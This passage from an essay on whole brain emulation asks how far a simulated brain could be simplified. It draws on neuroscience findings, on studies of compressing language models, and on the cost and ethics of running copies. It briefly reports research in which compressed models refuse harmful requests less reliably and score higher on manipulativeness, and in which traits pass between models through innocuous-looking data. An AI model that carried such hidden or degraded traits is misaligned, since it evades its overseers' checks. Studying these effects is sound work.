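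Lorber did not publish a full scientific account of the student, and scanners of that period measured thin layers poorly. The amount of tissue depends heavily on the layer's thickness. If the inside of the skull is a sphere of 1,400 cubic centimetres, a rim one millimetre thick contains about 60 cubic centimetres of tissue, while a rim one centimetre thick contains about 520. The grey matter of a healthy cortex, which contains its neurons' cell bodies, takes up roughly 500 cubic centimetres. A slice through the middle of a brain with the one-centimetre rim would still look about three-quarters empty.

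In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a better-documented but less remarkable case in *The Lancet*. The patient, a 44-year-old French civil servant with a family, had greatly enlarged fluid spaces in his brain and an IQ of 75. Pressure that builds slowly can squeeze and stretch tissue without killing a matching share of its neurons, and the computation a simulation needs depends on the number of neurons and synapses rather than the volume they occupy. These cases therefore provide no usable reduction factor.

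### Synapses lost while growing up

Healthy brains delete connections too. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues counted dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, in the prefrontal cortex of 32 people who had died at ages from birth to 91. Spines were two to three times as dense in childhood as in adulthood. Their density kept falling into the twenties, even though people become more capable over those years.

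Brain development removes synapses over many years, while activity and learning shape which ones survive. A scan of an adult captures a brain that has already gone through this pruning, so development is a weak precedent for pruning a simulation further. When adults lose many more synapses, the results are usually bad. Robert Terry and colleagues found in 1991 that mental decline in Alzheimer's disease tracked the loss of synapses more closely than it tracked plaques and tangles. Alzheimer's also does other damage and does not single out useless synapses, so this finding is a reason to avoid careless deletion, but it does not prove that no deletion would work.

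### Deleting the weakest synapses

A more careful proposal is to delete the weakest 50–90% of synapses. Synaptic strengths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most connections are weak and a few are very strong. Sen Song and colleagues measured connections between neurons in the rat's visual cortex in 2005 and found that the strongest 17% supplied about half the total strength. The logarithms of the strengths roughly followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 0.94. For such a distribution, the weakest fraction p of connections supplies a share of the total strength equal to

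Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this to three cuts. The third column uses the previous section's formula for loops, again starting from a circuit that multiplies its input by 10. The last column assumes that engineers strengthen the surviving connections to restore the total, and that inputs arrive independently.

| Connections deleted | Total strength lost | Loops multiply input by | Random variation in a cell's input, after strengthening |
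| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 17% | 3.9 | 1.2 times the original |
| 75% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 64% | 1.5 | 2.3 times |

Each weak connection contributes little, but the weakest 90% together supply most of the excitation. If they were removed, strengthening the others would restore the average, but each cell would then depend on fewer and larger inputs, so its activity would be noisier. These figures are rough, partly because Song and colleagues measured whole connections between pairs of cells, each of which often consists of several synapses.

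Experiments give conflicting evidence about how much weak synapses matter. In 2015 Lee Cossell and colleagues found that the strongest connections in the mouse's visual cortex joined neurons with similar responses. In a model, the many weak connections contributed little to what a cell responded to, which favours pruning them. But in 2021 Benjamin Scholl and colleagues compared the size and activity of individual synapses in the ferret's visual cortex and found no special role for strong ones. A cell's preference seemed to depend on how many synapses a stimulus activated. If that holds generally, deleting the weakest 90% of synapses would remove much of what makes a neuron respond selectively.

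Weak synapses may also make strong ones work better. In a 2012 model by Jun-nosuke Teramae and colleagues, many weak inputs kept each neuron close to its firing threshold, so a single strong input could reliably set off a spike.

A program that simplified a simulated brain by deleting the weakest synapses first would remove some that may be a reserve for learning. Dimitra Vardalaki and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 30% of the protrusions on certain neurons in adult mice were thin filaments with "silent" synapses, which pass almost no current at rest. They could make these synapses work by pairing chemical signals with activity in the cell.

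Artificial networks often keep working after heavy pruning. Nobody has yet reported testing this in a detailed brain simulation. Such a test would have to measure learning as well as current activity.

### What a model with fixed connections cannot do

Neurons signal to each other in milliseconds, but their connections change more slowly. Short-term plasticity affects a synapse for up to a few seconds after use. Long-term plasticity changes a synapse's strength over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days or weeks.

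Most brain simulations include fast signalling, sometimes with short-term plasticity, and hold slower processes constant. Zanichelli and colleagues write that their own survey offers "only a glimpse" of plasticity and neuromodulation. Slower changes are left out mainly because nobody knows the correct learning rules. The microscopes that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they cannot show how the same synapses change from one day to the next. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. If a learning rule takes 100 operations each time a synapse receives a spike, a human brain whose neurons fire once per second needs 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s for it, about 5% of the earlier event-driven total. The memory for each synapse may double.

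Fixed connections are good enough for models of a worm's crawling or a fly's feeding reflex. A human brain model with fixed connections might recognise friends and use old memories. It might also hold a telephone number in mind, since looping activity can store information briefly, but it would lose the number once that activity faded.

The patient Henry Molaison is partly comparable to a brain model with fixed connections. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it soon after it ended. He still got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror over several days of practice, but the model could not learn even that. It might work for short, separate tasks if it restarted from the same saved state each time, but it could not learn a new job.

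### Rules for changing synapses

The best-known learning rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. With Δt as the receiving cell's spike time minus the sending cell's, the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

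A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋, often around 20 milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be. If A₊ is 1%, τ₊ is 20 milliseconds and the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, the synapse strengthens by about 0.6%.

This rule summarises experiments in which researchers made two cells fire one after the other, typically dozens of times at a steady rate. It fails when the rate changes. In 2001 Jesper Sjöström and colleagues found that, at very low rates, firing the cells in the order that should strengthen a synapse did not strengthen it. At high rates, synapses got stronger whichever cell fired first.

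Calcium-based rules come closer to the mechanism. Calcium enters the receiving side of a synapse during activity, and a moderate amount weakens the synapse while a large amount strengthens it. A simplified version of the rule that Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel published in 2012 is

dw/dt = P(1 − w) − Dw

where w is the strength on a scale from 0 to 1. D is positive when calcium exceeds a lower threshold, P is positive when it exceeds a higher one, and both are otherwise zero. Spike timing and firing rate both affect the calcium level, so one equation can cover experiments that need separate timing rules.

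Many of the original experiments used unnaturally high calcium concentrations around the cells. In 2020, Yanis Inglebert and colleagues repeated the pairing experiment in the rat hippocampus at more natural levels. Pairs of single spikes did not change synapses at 1.3 or 1.5 millimolar and only weakened them at 1.8. Strengthening returned when the cells fired in bursts or at high rates. A simulation that applied the textbook timing rule to every pair of spikes would therefore change synapses that should stay the same.

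Learning in living animals can also link events seconds apart. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues found that, in mice running on a treadmill, a single long voltage surge in a hippocampal neuron's dendrites could make the neuron respond to a location from then on. The surge strengthened inputs active seconds before or after it, which the classic rule, with its window of tens of milliseconds, cannot explain. A point neuron has no dendrites to produce the surge, so a model reduced to point neurons would need another way to trigger the same change.

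The most encouraging result for reduction came from the Blue Brain Project, where Giuseppe Chindemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that one calcium rule with a single set of parameters could account for the available experiments on several types of connection between cortical pyramidal cells. The differences between types came from the cells' shapes and the positions of their synapses. This supports scale separation, since one short rule replaced a great deal of chemistry, but the rule worked inside detailed neuron models. In a point neuron it would probably need different settings for each type of connection. Its predictions for learning in a living brain are also largely untested.

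In 2025 Thomas Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine. Simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 processor-hours. If each processor core performs 10¹⁰ operations per second, that is nearly 10¹⁶ operations for each simulated second. A calcium rule updated 100 times a second might need only 1,000 operations for the same second. Such a rule could therefore reduce the computation needed for learning by a factor of about 10¹³, far more than for any other part of the brain considered so far, if it gives the right changes over months.

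### Drugs, sleep and genes

One argument against such a rule is that small molecular changes affect how people learn. Benzodiazepines and sleep loss impair memory, and researchers have linked a variant of a single gene to differences in thinking. A reduced model with slightly wrong chemistry might therefore behave like a person permanently on medication, with altered moods and habits.

Benzodiazepines are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A patient given midazolam before a medical procedure may talk normally and later remember nothing of it. The drug acts on an ion channel that inhibits neurons within milliseconds, so it changes fast signalling and affects learning indirectly. A model with adjustable inhibition strength might reproduce much of the effect without simulating drug molecules.

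The effect of sleep loss on memory depends on when it happens. In 2021, Chloe Newbury and colleagues pooled decades of experiments and found that going without sleep before learning lowered later memory scores by about 0.62 standard deviations, while going without it afterwards lowered them by about 0.28. The first effect may come partly from poor attention, so the second is better evidence that the brain keeps processing memories during sleep. Although the second effect is fairly small, an emulation would still need some equivalent of sleep, because a modest loss every night could add up over years.

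The gene usually cited is COMT, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A common variant changes one amino acid and makes the enzyme less active. In 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues reported that this difference explained about 4% of the variation in errors on a card-sorting test. Later work mostly did not support a broad effect. In 2008 Jennifer Barnett and colleagues combined 46 studies, covering about 9,000 people, and found no significant link with most measures of cognition. The exception was IQ, which differed by 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point. COMT is therefore poor evidence that thinking is highly sensitive to molecular detail.

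Experiments on mice make a stronger case. In 1998 Karl Peter Giese and colleagues changed one amino acid in CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium activates at synapses. The mice lost a major form of synaptic strengthening in the hippocampus and could not learn the location of a hidden platform in a pool. This tiny molecular change had a large effect on learning, but a short rule could represent it by setting P, the strengthening term, to zero, as long as someone already knew what the mutation did.

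The enzyme PKMζ is less essential to memory than it first appeared. A drug meant to block it erased established memories in rats, which suggested that the enzyme was needed to store them. In 2013, two groups bred mice without PKMζ and found that they learned and remembered normally. Later work indicated that a related enzyme takes over when PKMζ is missing. A rule fitted only to normal animals would not predict this substitution, just as a circuit model fitted in one state can fail in another. The detailed simulation would predict it only if it included the second enzyme.

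## Evidence from shrinking trained neural networks

Trained AI models are the one case in which engineers already build an expensive system once, derive cheaper versions from it and run copies for millions of users. Over its life, a language model typically costs significantly more to run than to train, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues point out in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), so companies have good reason to look for large reductions. Shrinking a given model usually cuts its memory use or running time by a factor of two to four, and often makes it worse at difficult work. Much larger savings mostly come from training other models.

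### Distillation

A network that recognises digits or predicts the next word gives each possible answer a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. In distillation, a large "teacher" and a small "student" process the same example at a raised temperature. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

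L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match. Suppose both networks see a handwritten 2 that looks slightly like a 3 (the scores are invented):

| | "2" | "3" | "7" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's scores | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 5 | 65% | 24% | 11% |
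| Student's scores | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 1 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Student's probabilities at T = 5 | 58% | 21% | 21% |

At the normal temperature, both networks give the right answer a probability close to 1. At T = 5 the loss, without the factor T², is 0.90. It would fall to 0.86 if the student learned that this digit looks more like a 3 than a 7, which it can't learn from the correct label, "2".

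Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their teacher network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A student network with about half as many parameters made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they raised a single number that controlled how often it answered "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

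Busbridge and colleagues measured when distillation is worthwhile, using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With enough data and computing power, a small model trained directly on text does at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation takes less computation up to a certain budget, provided the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as training many students. For a single small model with no existing teacher, direct training takes less computation. No dataset exists from which to train a particular simulated person from scratch, so the detailed simulation would be much harder to skip than a large language model is.

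They also found a "capacity gap", where improving the teacher beyond a certain point makes a student of fixed size worse. In every case, the student's probabilities matched the teacher's less closely as the teacher improved, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants a faithful copy rather than a good score.

The computation needed for distillation also depends heavily on the teacher's size. For each token (a word or part of a word), training a student with N parameters takes about 6N operations, and running a teacher with M parameters takes about 2M. Running the teacher therefore takes about M/(3N) times as much computation as training the student. That is about three times as much if the teacher is 10 times larger than the student, and over 3,000 times as much if it is 10,000 times larger.

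The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known distilled reasoning models in January 2025. It trained these smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its large model R1. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is harder. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
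| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has about a ninetieth of the teacher's parameters and keeps 95% of its score on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, after subtracting what guessing would earn, it keeps only about half. Using a smaller model reduces arithmetic much less than memory, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Per token, the 7-billion model does about a fifth of R1's arithmetic, and the 32-billion model does almost as much as R1.

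DeepSeek made these students from models that other companies had already trained on trillions of tokens, and used R1 to teach them to reason at length. The students are therefore not reduced versions of R1 in the sense that premise 2 requires.

### Pruning and quantisation

Modern pruning methods choose which weights to delete by watching the network process sample inputs. If W is a layer's table of weights and X is its sample inputs, the SparseGPT method looks for a table W̃ with the required number of zeros that minimises

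‖WX − W̃X‖²

so that the layer's outputs change as little as possible on the samples. Suppose a unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b, and b is always twice a in the samples. Deleting the weight on b and raising the weight on a to 1.1 then changes nothing. But if an unfamiliar input has b equal to minus twice a, the output should be 0.7a and the pruned unit gives 1.1a.

To explain why pruning works, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposes that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could have learned the task alone. To find it, researchers train the large network, prune it, return the surviving weights to their starting values and train again. The subnetwork can match the original's accuracy and sometimes learns faster. Nobody knows which weights to keep until they have trained the large network, so they can't skip that computationally demanding step. *A Survey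 of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency and scaling to larger networks as open problems.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Language models usually use 16 bits per weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, which are scaled separately for each small group of weights.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

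| Version | Size | Tokens per second | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Time to make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 15.0 GB | 41,500 | 61.4% | 76.8% | 30.2% | – |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 5.4 GB | 41,600 | 61.4% | 71.6% | 19.8% | 10 minutes |
| Half the weights pruned anywhere | 15.0 GB | 42,400 | 48.3% | 36.9% | 8.4% | 4 minutes |
| Two of every four weights pruned | 15.0 GB | 72,500 | 28.3% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 4 minutes |
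| Distilled to half the width | 8.5 GB | 68,600 | 58.0% | 51.6% | 12.4% | about 120 hours on a large cluster |

Deleting half the weights without restricting where the deletions fell saved almost no memory or computation, because the software still stored the zeros and the chip still multiplied by them. The chip could skip the zeros only when they followed a regular pattern, and that version of the model was nearly useless. Quantisation made the model 2.8 times smaller with little loss on most scores, but it did not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

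Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning. This is true of the distilled model but misleading for the heavily pruned one, which they credit with 68% of the original's knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so the pruned model's score of 28.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. After subtracting that 25% from both models' MMLU scores, the pruned model keeps 9% of the original's score. It keeps 12% of the original's score on GSM8K, so it lost facts and arithmetic about equally.

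The sample inputs used to decide what to prune also affect how well the pruned model performs. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning and science problems instead of general web text to choose which weights to prune, the GSM8K score of the model with half its weights pruned rose from 36.9% to 55%. Engineers who simplify a brain using samples from ordinary days might likewise damage abilities it needs only in an emergency.

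Results also vary between models. Four-bit quantisation cut Llama's MATH-500 score by a third, but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's only from 75.6% to 72.6%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 4-bit weights as effectively lossless for reasoning models, but warns that scores drop more on harder tasks. Larger models generally tolerate compression better. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of several models and tested whether they followed every instruction in a prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72% to 64%, and a 70-billion-parameter model's fell from 83% to 81%.

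Storing each of a model's weights in fewer than 4 bits may not further reduce the amount of weight data the processor reads per answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that one 3-bit model wrote 32% more text to reach its answers, and that the models that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the most. Going from 16 bits to 3 makes the weights 5.3 times smaller, but with 32% more text the processor reads only about 4 times less weight data per answer. A 4-bit model achieves about the same reduction because its answers stay about the same length.

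### Losses that average scores hide

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image-recognition networks at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but 637 of the 1,000 categories did significantly better or worse than that average change. Most of the loss was in a small number of categories. Pruning also changed the networks' most common answer for 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. These images tended to be difficult, and even the unpruned networks got only about 40% of them right.

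However, their method also found 2,019 changed answers after merely rounding the weights to 16 bits, which barely affected accuracy. By the reasoning of the noise-level test, about two-fifths of the 5,136 changes may be ordinary variation.

Rare facts are among the things language models lose when they are compressed. Ning and colleagues tested more than 35 compressed models and found that general exam knowledge survived better than detailed knowledge about particular people and characters, especially after pruning. This is worrying for anyone who wants to preserve a person, because most events in a life happen once and other people remember few of them.

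A short test in English would miss some of the accuracy that models lose when they are shrunk. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that 4-bit models lost up to 23% of their accuracy on average when they had to find information in inputs of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Accuracy could fall up to five times as much in other languages as in English.

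Small failures also compound over a long task. After Ning and colleagues pruned two of every four weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it followed 53% of individual instructions, down from 82%, and satisfied every instruction in 39% of prompts, down from 75%. Ordinary errors are enough to explain the second drop, which Ning and colleagues interpret as a loss of coordination. The prompts contain about 1.5 instructions on average, so if each instruction failed independently, the model would satisfy roughly 40% of the prompts. By the same arithmetic, a worker that gets 99% of steps right will finish only 37% of 100-step jobs without a mistake.

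Shrinking a network can distort its confidence even when its knowledge survives. Hinton and colleagues' student network had learned to recognise 3s but gave that answer too rarely, and one adjustment mostly corrected this. In 2024 Irina Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation lowered language models' confidence in correct answers, particularly where the original model already had low confidence. A simplified mind with this fault might know as much as the original but hesitate more.

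Compression also changes character. When Ning and colleagues asked compressed models to play a role, the pruned models kept 88% of the original's score for accurate knowledge of the character, but only 75% for behaving like the character and 74% for varied expression. The compressed models also answered personality questionnaires differently, and their scores for traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness tended to rise. Some of this may be noise, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. A role that a model plays on request is also much less stable than a person's character, so these results are a reason to test for such changes in a simulated person, but they don't show how large the changes would be.

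Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found no correlation between how much ability a model kept and how well it still refused harmful requests. An employer who tested only the skills of a simplified brain simulation could therefore miss a change in its scruples.

### Traits the training data do not show

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. In the original experiments, the effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model, so the numbers probably did not contain a hidden message that any reader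 could decode.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains small add-on tables instead of all of a network's weights. If that is right, the effect may be weak or absent when engineers train all of the student's weights.

Inheriting unlisted traits would be partly useful to someone copying a person, since nobody could list every trait worth keeping. But the student could also inherit the detailed simulation's faults. If errors in the simulated chemistry had made the simulation slightly depressed, a student trained only on its accounting work might become depressed too, and checking the accounts would not reveal it. The risk is probably greatest for a student pruned from the original, because the two start from the same weights. A small network with a different design would be less likely to inherit either the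 faults or the unlisted good traits.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than compression alone could explain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score gets 13 times cheaper every year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. That drop is unusually steep, since the average rate would give a factor of about 47 over 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slow to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

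GPT-5.6 Luna is a later-generation model, not a compressed copy of o3, and its lower price also reflects better chips and competition between companies. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that prices fell more slowly overall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked only at models that anyone may download and run, then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. This includes gains from better training data, networks that run only partly for each token, and distillation, so shrinking existing models must contribute less.

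The trend does support a weak version of premise 2, in which the only goal is to do a job. The first system that can do a task usually uses far more computation than the task requires. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the most capable models by a year or less. But these small models later match the larger ones' scores without preserving any particular model's knowledge, habits or internal workings. Someone who hoped to survive as a reduced model would instead be replaced by a system that could do the same job.

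### How far the comparison with brains holds

A language model repeats the same few simple operations in every layer. Engineers know its equations exactly and can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the output. Programmers would also know every equation in a detailed brain simulation, even if some of those equations described the brain incorrectly. But the simulation would be harder to train because a neuron either fires or does not, so a small change to a synapse may have no effect or may suddenly add or remove a spike.

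Language models can also produce training data cheaply. The distilled version of Llama in the table learned from about 200 billion tokens, according to von Rad and colleagues. At the original model's measured speed, one chip could process that many in about 1,300 hours, for around $4,000 at $3 an hour. The same money would buy the electricity for only about two thousandths of a second of detailed human brain simulation. A simulated person would also need a body and surroundings that respond to what they do, whereas the language model needs only text.

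Success is easier to define for a smaller language model than for a simplified copy of a person, because most benchmarks have right answers and a company can decide how many extra mistakes it will accept for a lower price. A reduced model of an accountant could take similar accounting tests, but the only way to check whether it would comfort a friend as that particular person would is to compare it with the detailed simulation. Language-model benchmarks also measure almost nothing about later learning, since companies usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. The lottery-ticket experiments show that some pruned networks can learn well, but those networks start again from their original weights, which for a person would mean going back to infancy.

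Brain simulations could be compressed by more than the modest amounts achieved with language models. Pruning and quantisation leave the equation for each artificial unit unchanged because it is already very simple, whereas a detailed brain simulation has much more to remove inside each cell. Surrogates for single neurons are better evidence about how far cells can be simplified. The results from language models apply mainly after this simplification, once the neurons are simple and the memory for synapses limits the size of the machine.

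Storing each synapse's values in 4 bits instead of 32 would shrink the synapse from 16 bytes to about 5.5, so the test case that needed 34,000 chips would need only about 12,000. This saving suits a model with fixed connections much better than one that must keep learning, because coarse rounding prevents learning in small steps.

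## What copying saves, and whether the copies would be worth running

A copy of a simulated brain has exactly the same stored state as the original, so a copy of a simulated accountant already knows accounting. Copying spreads the one-time cost of creating the simulation over more minds, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running each one.

### The price of an hour

On average, running a copy for an hour costs

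(F + R)/H + c/k

F is the cost of the first simulation, including the scan, and R is the cost of finding the reduced model. H is the total number of hours the copies run. The detailed simulation costs c per hour to run, and k is the reduction factor.

One estimate of c comes from a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, by a writer who posts as djbinder. Its central estimate for running a human brain in real time is $40,000 an hour, the rent on 20,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each. This assumes event-driven updating, lower precision and the deletion of nearly half the synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe. Without the deletion, the figure would be about $80,000. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations, and djbinder calls the estimates rough.

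Suppose F is $10 billion and the copies run for a total of 100 million hours, or about 11,400 copies running nonstop for a year. F then adds $100 to the price of each hour. It may well add more, since Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions.

R depends mainly on how long researchers have to run the detailed simulation to produce training data. At $40,000 an hour, one year of simulated life costs about $350 million and a hundred years about $35 billion.

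| Reduction factor | Running cost | Total before R | Total with 1 year of training data | Total with 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,100 | – | – |
| 100 | $400 | $500 | $504 | $850 |
| 1,000 | $40 | $140 | $144 | $490 |
| 1 million | $0.04 | $100 | $104 | $450 |

If the reduction factor, k, is 1, no number of copies can bring the price below $40,000 an hour. djbinder puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour. With a reduction factor of 1,000, the copies would be cheaper than that if one year of training data is enough, but not if researchers need a hundred years. In the second case, raising the factor from 1,000 to a million would save only $40 an hour. Running the copies for longer would help more, and at a factor of 1,000 the price would drop below $200 an hour after about 280 million hours.

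The more the copies run, the more it pays to spend on R. Saving a dollar an hour is worth $100 million over 100 million hours and $10 billion over 10 billion hours. Kent (2019) argues in *Replication Ethics* that engineers need to make an emulation more efficient only once, so even very costly work pays off if there are enough copies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI models in *Train once, deploy many*. Doubling a company's computing power lets it run twice as many copies and also make each one more efficient, so its output more than doubles.

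Erdil and Besiroglu note that companies commonly train a leading AI model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. An unreduced emulation, by contrast, needs the same 20,000 chips for every copy. djbinder cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, these chips could run 2,000 copies, which would take almost six years to complete 100 million hours. With a reduction factor of 1,000, just 1% of the chips could run 20,000 copies and finish in seven months.

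But a factor of 1,000 is hard to reach, because the number of chips depends mostly on memory. Twenty chips hold 1.6 terabytes, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. No method of rounding can fit a synapse into that space, so the reduced model would have to drop nearly all of the synapses or replace the network with something quite different, as whole-brain distillation does. Cheaper memory could also bring the price down to $40 an hour, but by lowering c, not by simplifying the model.

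### Running a person to make training data

These figures for R assume a fairly simple first simulation, with five compartments per neuron. At the Blue Brain Project's rate of energy use, simulating an hour of human brain activity would use about $7.8 billion of electricity, and producing a year of training data would use about $68 trillion. Spread over 100 million hours, that would add $680,000 to the price of each hour, whatever the reduction factor.

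Researchers could collect the data faster by copying the detailed simulation. For example, they could use 2 million chips to run 100 copies from the same saved state for a year each. The 100 versions of that year would help them learn how the person responds to different situations. To learn how the person changes over decades, they would have to run one copy through those decades in order. djbinder thinks an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so simulating a century would take at least 20 years. At that speed, each hour of simulated life would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000.

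If the simulation is conscious, it has to live through all of this to produce the data. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for several million simulated years before she can think coherently, then spend about ten million more testing and reshaping her values. They erase her memory, trick her into believing she has escaped, and put her through betrayal and bereavement to see how she reacts. For office work, they keep restarting her in the state where she performs best, in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

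Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, and conclude there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone solves these problems. Emma's engineers want to make her safe and useful, not to reduce the computing power she needs, but distillation would involve much of the same treatment. It also requires running a mind through many situations, resetting it and running it again.

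At $40,000 an hour, Emma's ten million years of testing would cost $3.5 quadrillion, roughly thirty times what the world economy produces in a year. With a reduction factor of a million, the same testing would cost $3.5 billion. So mistreatment on that scale is affordable only after the simplification has worked, and the high price of running the first simulation gives it some protection from such treatment.

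Consent before the scan helps, but it isn't enough. A volunteer might agree to one pleasant simulated year, and every copy would remember agreeing, but a copy that changed its mind would need some way to stop. Researchers could also avoid causing pain, but a reduced model trained without fear, grief or illness might handle them badly. When the hundred parallel runs ended, there would be a hundred people, each with a year of separate memories, and somebody would have to either pay to keep them running or switch them off. Storing their files would cost far less than running them, and they could be restarted later.

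### An economy of copied workers

Hanson gives a formula much like the one above in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He says competition would push the wage for each job down to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training one emulation for the job, plus whatever extra it takes to make two productive emulations compete. The person scanned for each job could be the best suited alive, and MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* reports that he expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans. Each of these people would need a separate scan, and probably separate distillation too, although the later ones should cost less.

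In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that an economy run by brain emulations could double in size in a month or less. Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of skilled people to operate them. If factories could make workers as fast as machines, that limit would disappear. The argument depends on how much hardware each worker needs. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a worker who needs 20,000 of them would cost hundreds of millions, while one who needs 20 would cost several hundred thousand.

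Competition makes it hard to recover the one-time cost. If two companies each own an emulated lawyer, each can win business by undercutting the other until the price is close to c/k, and neither earns back F or R. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers and charge more than the running cost, much as software companies do. This strategy works only while no rival family is equally good. Theft is also a danger, because a thief could make millions of enslaved copies from one stolen file.

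Hanson also expects most working copies to be short-lived. A copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware all day, so each hour of its work costs three times as much as an hour from a copy that ends after its shift. With a reduction factor of 1,000, the costs are $120 and $40 per hour of work. Short-lived copies would also be easier to distil, because the reduced model has to stay accurate for only a few hours. A thousand eight-hour shifts of training data would cost $320 million, less than a single continuous year. But nothing a copy learned during its shift would survive, and being created for one day's work is one of the things that happen to Emma.

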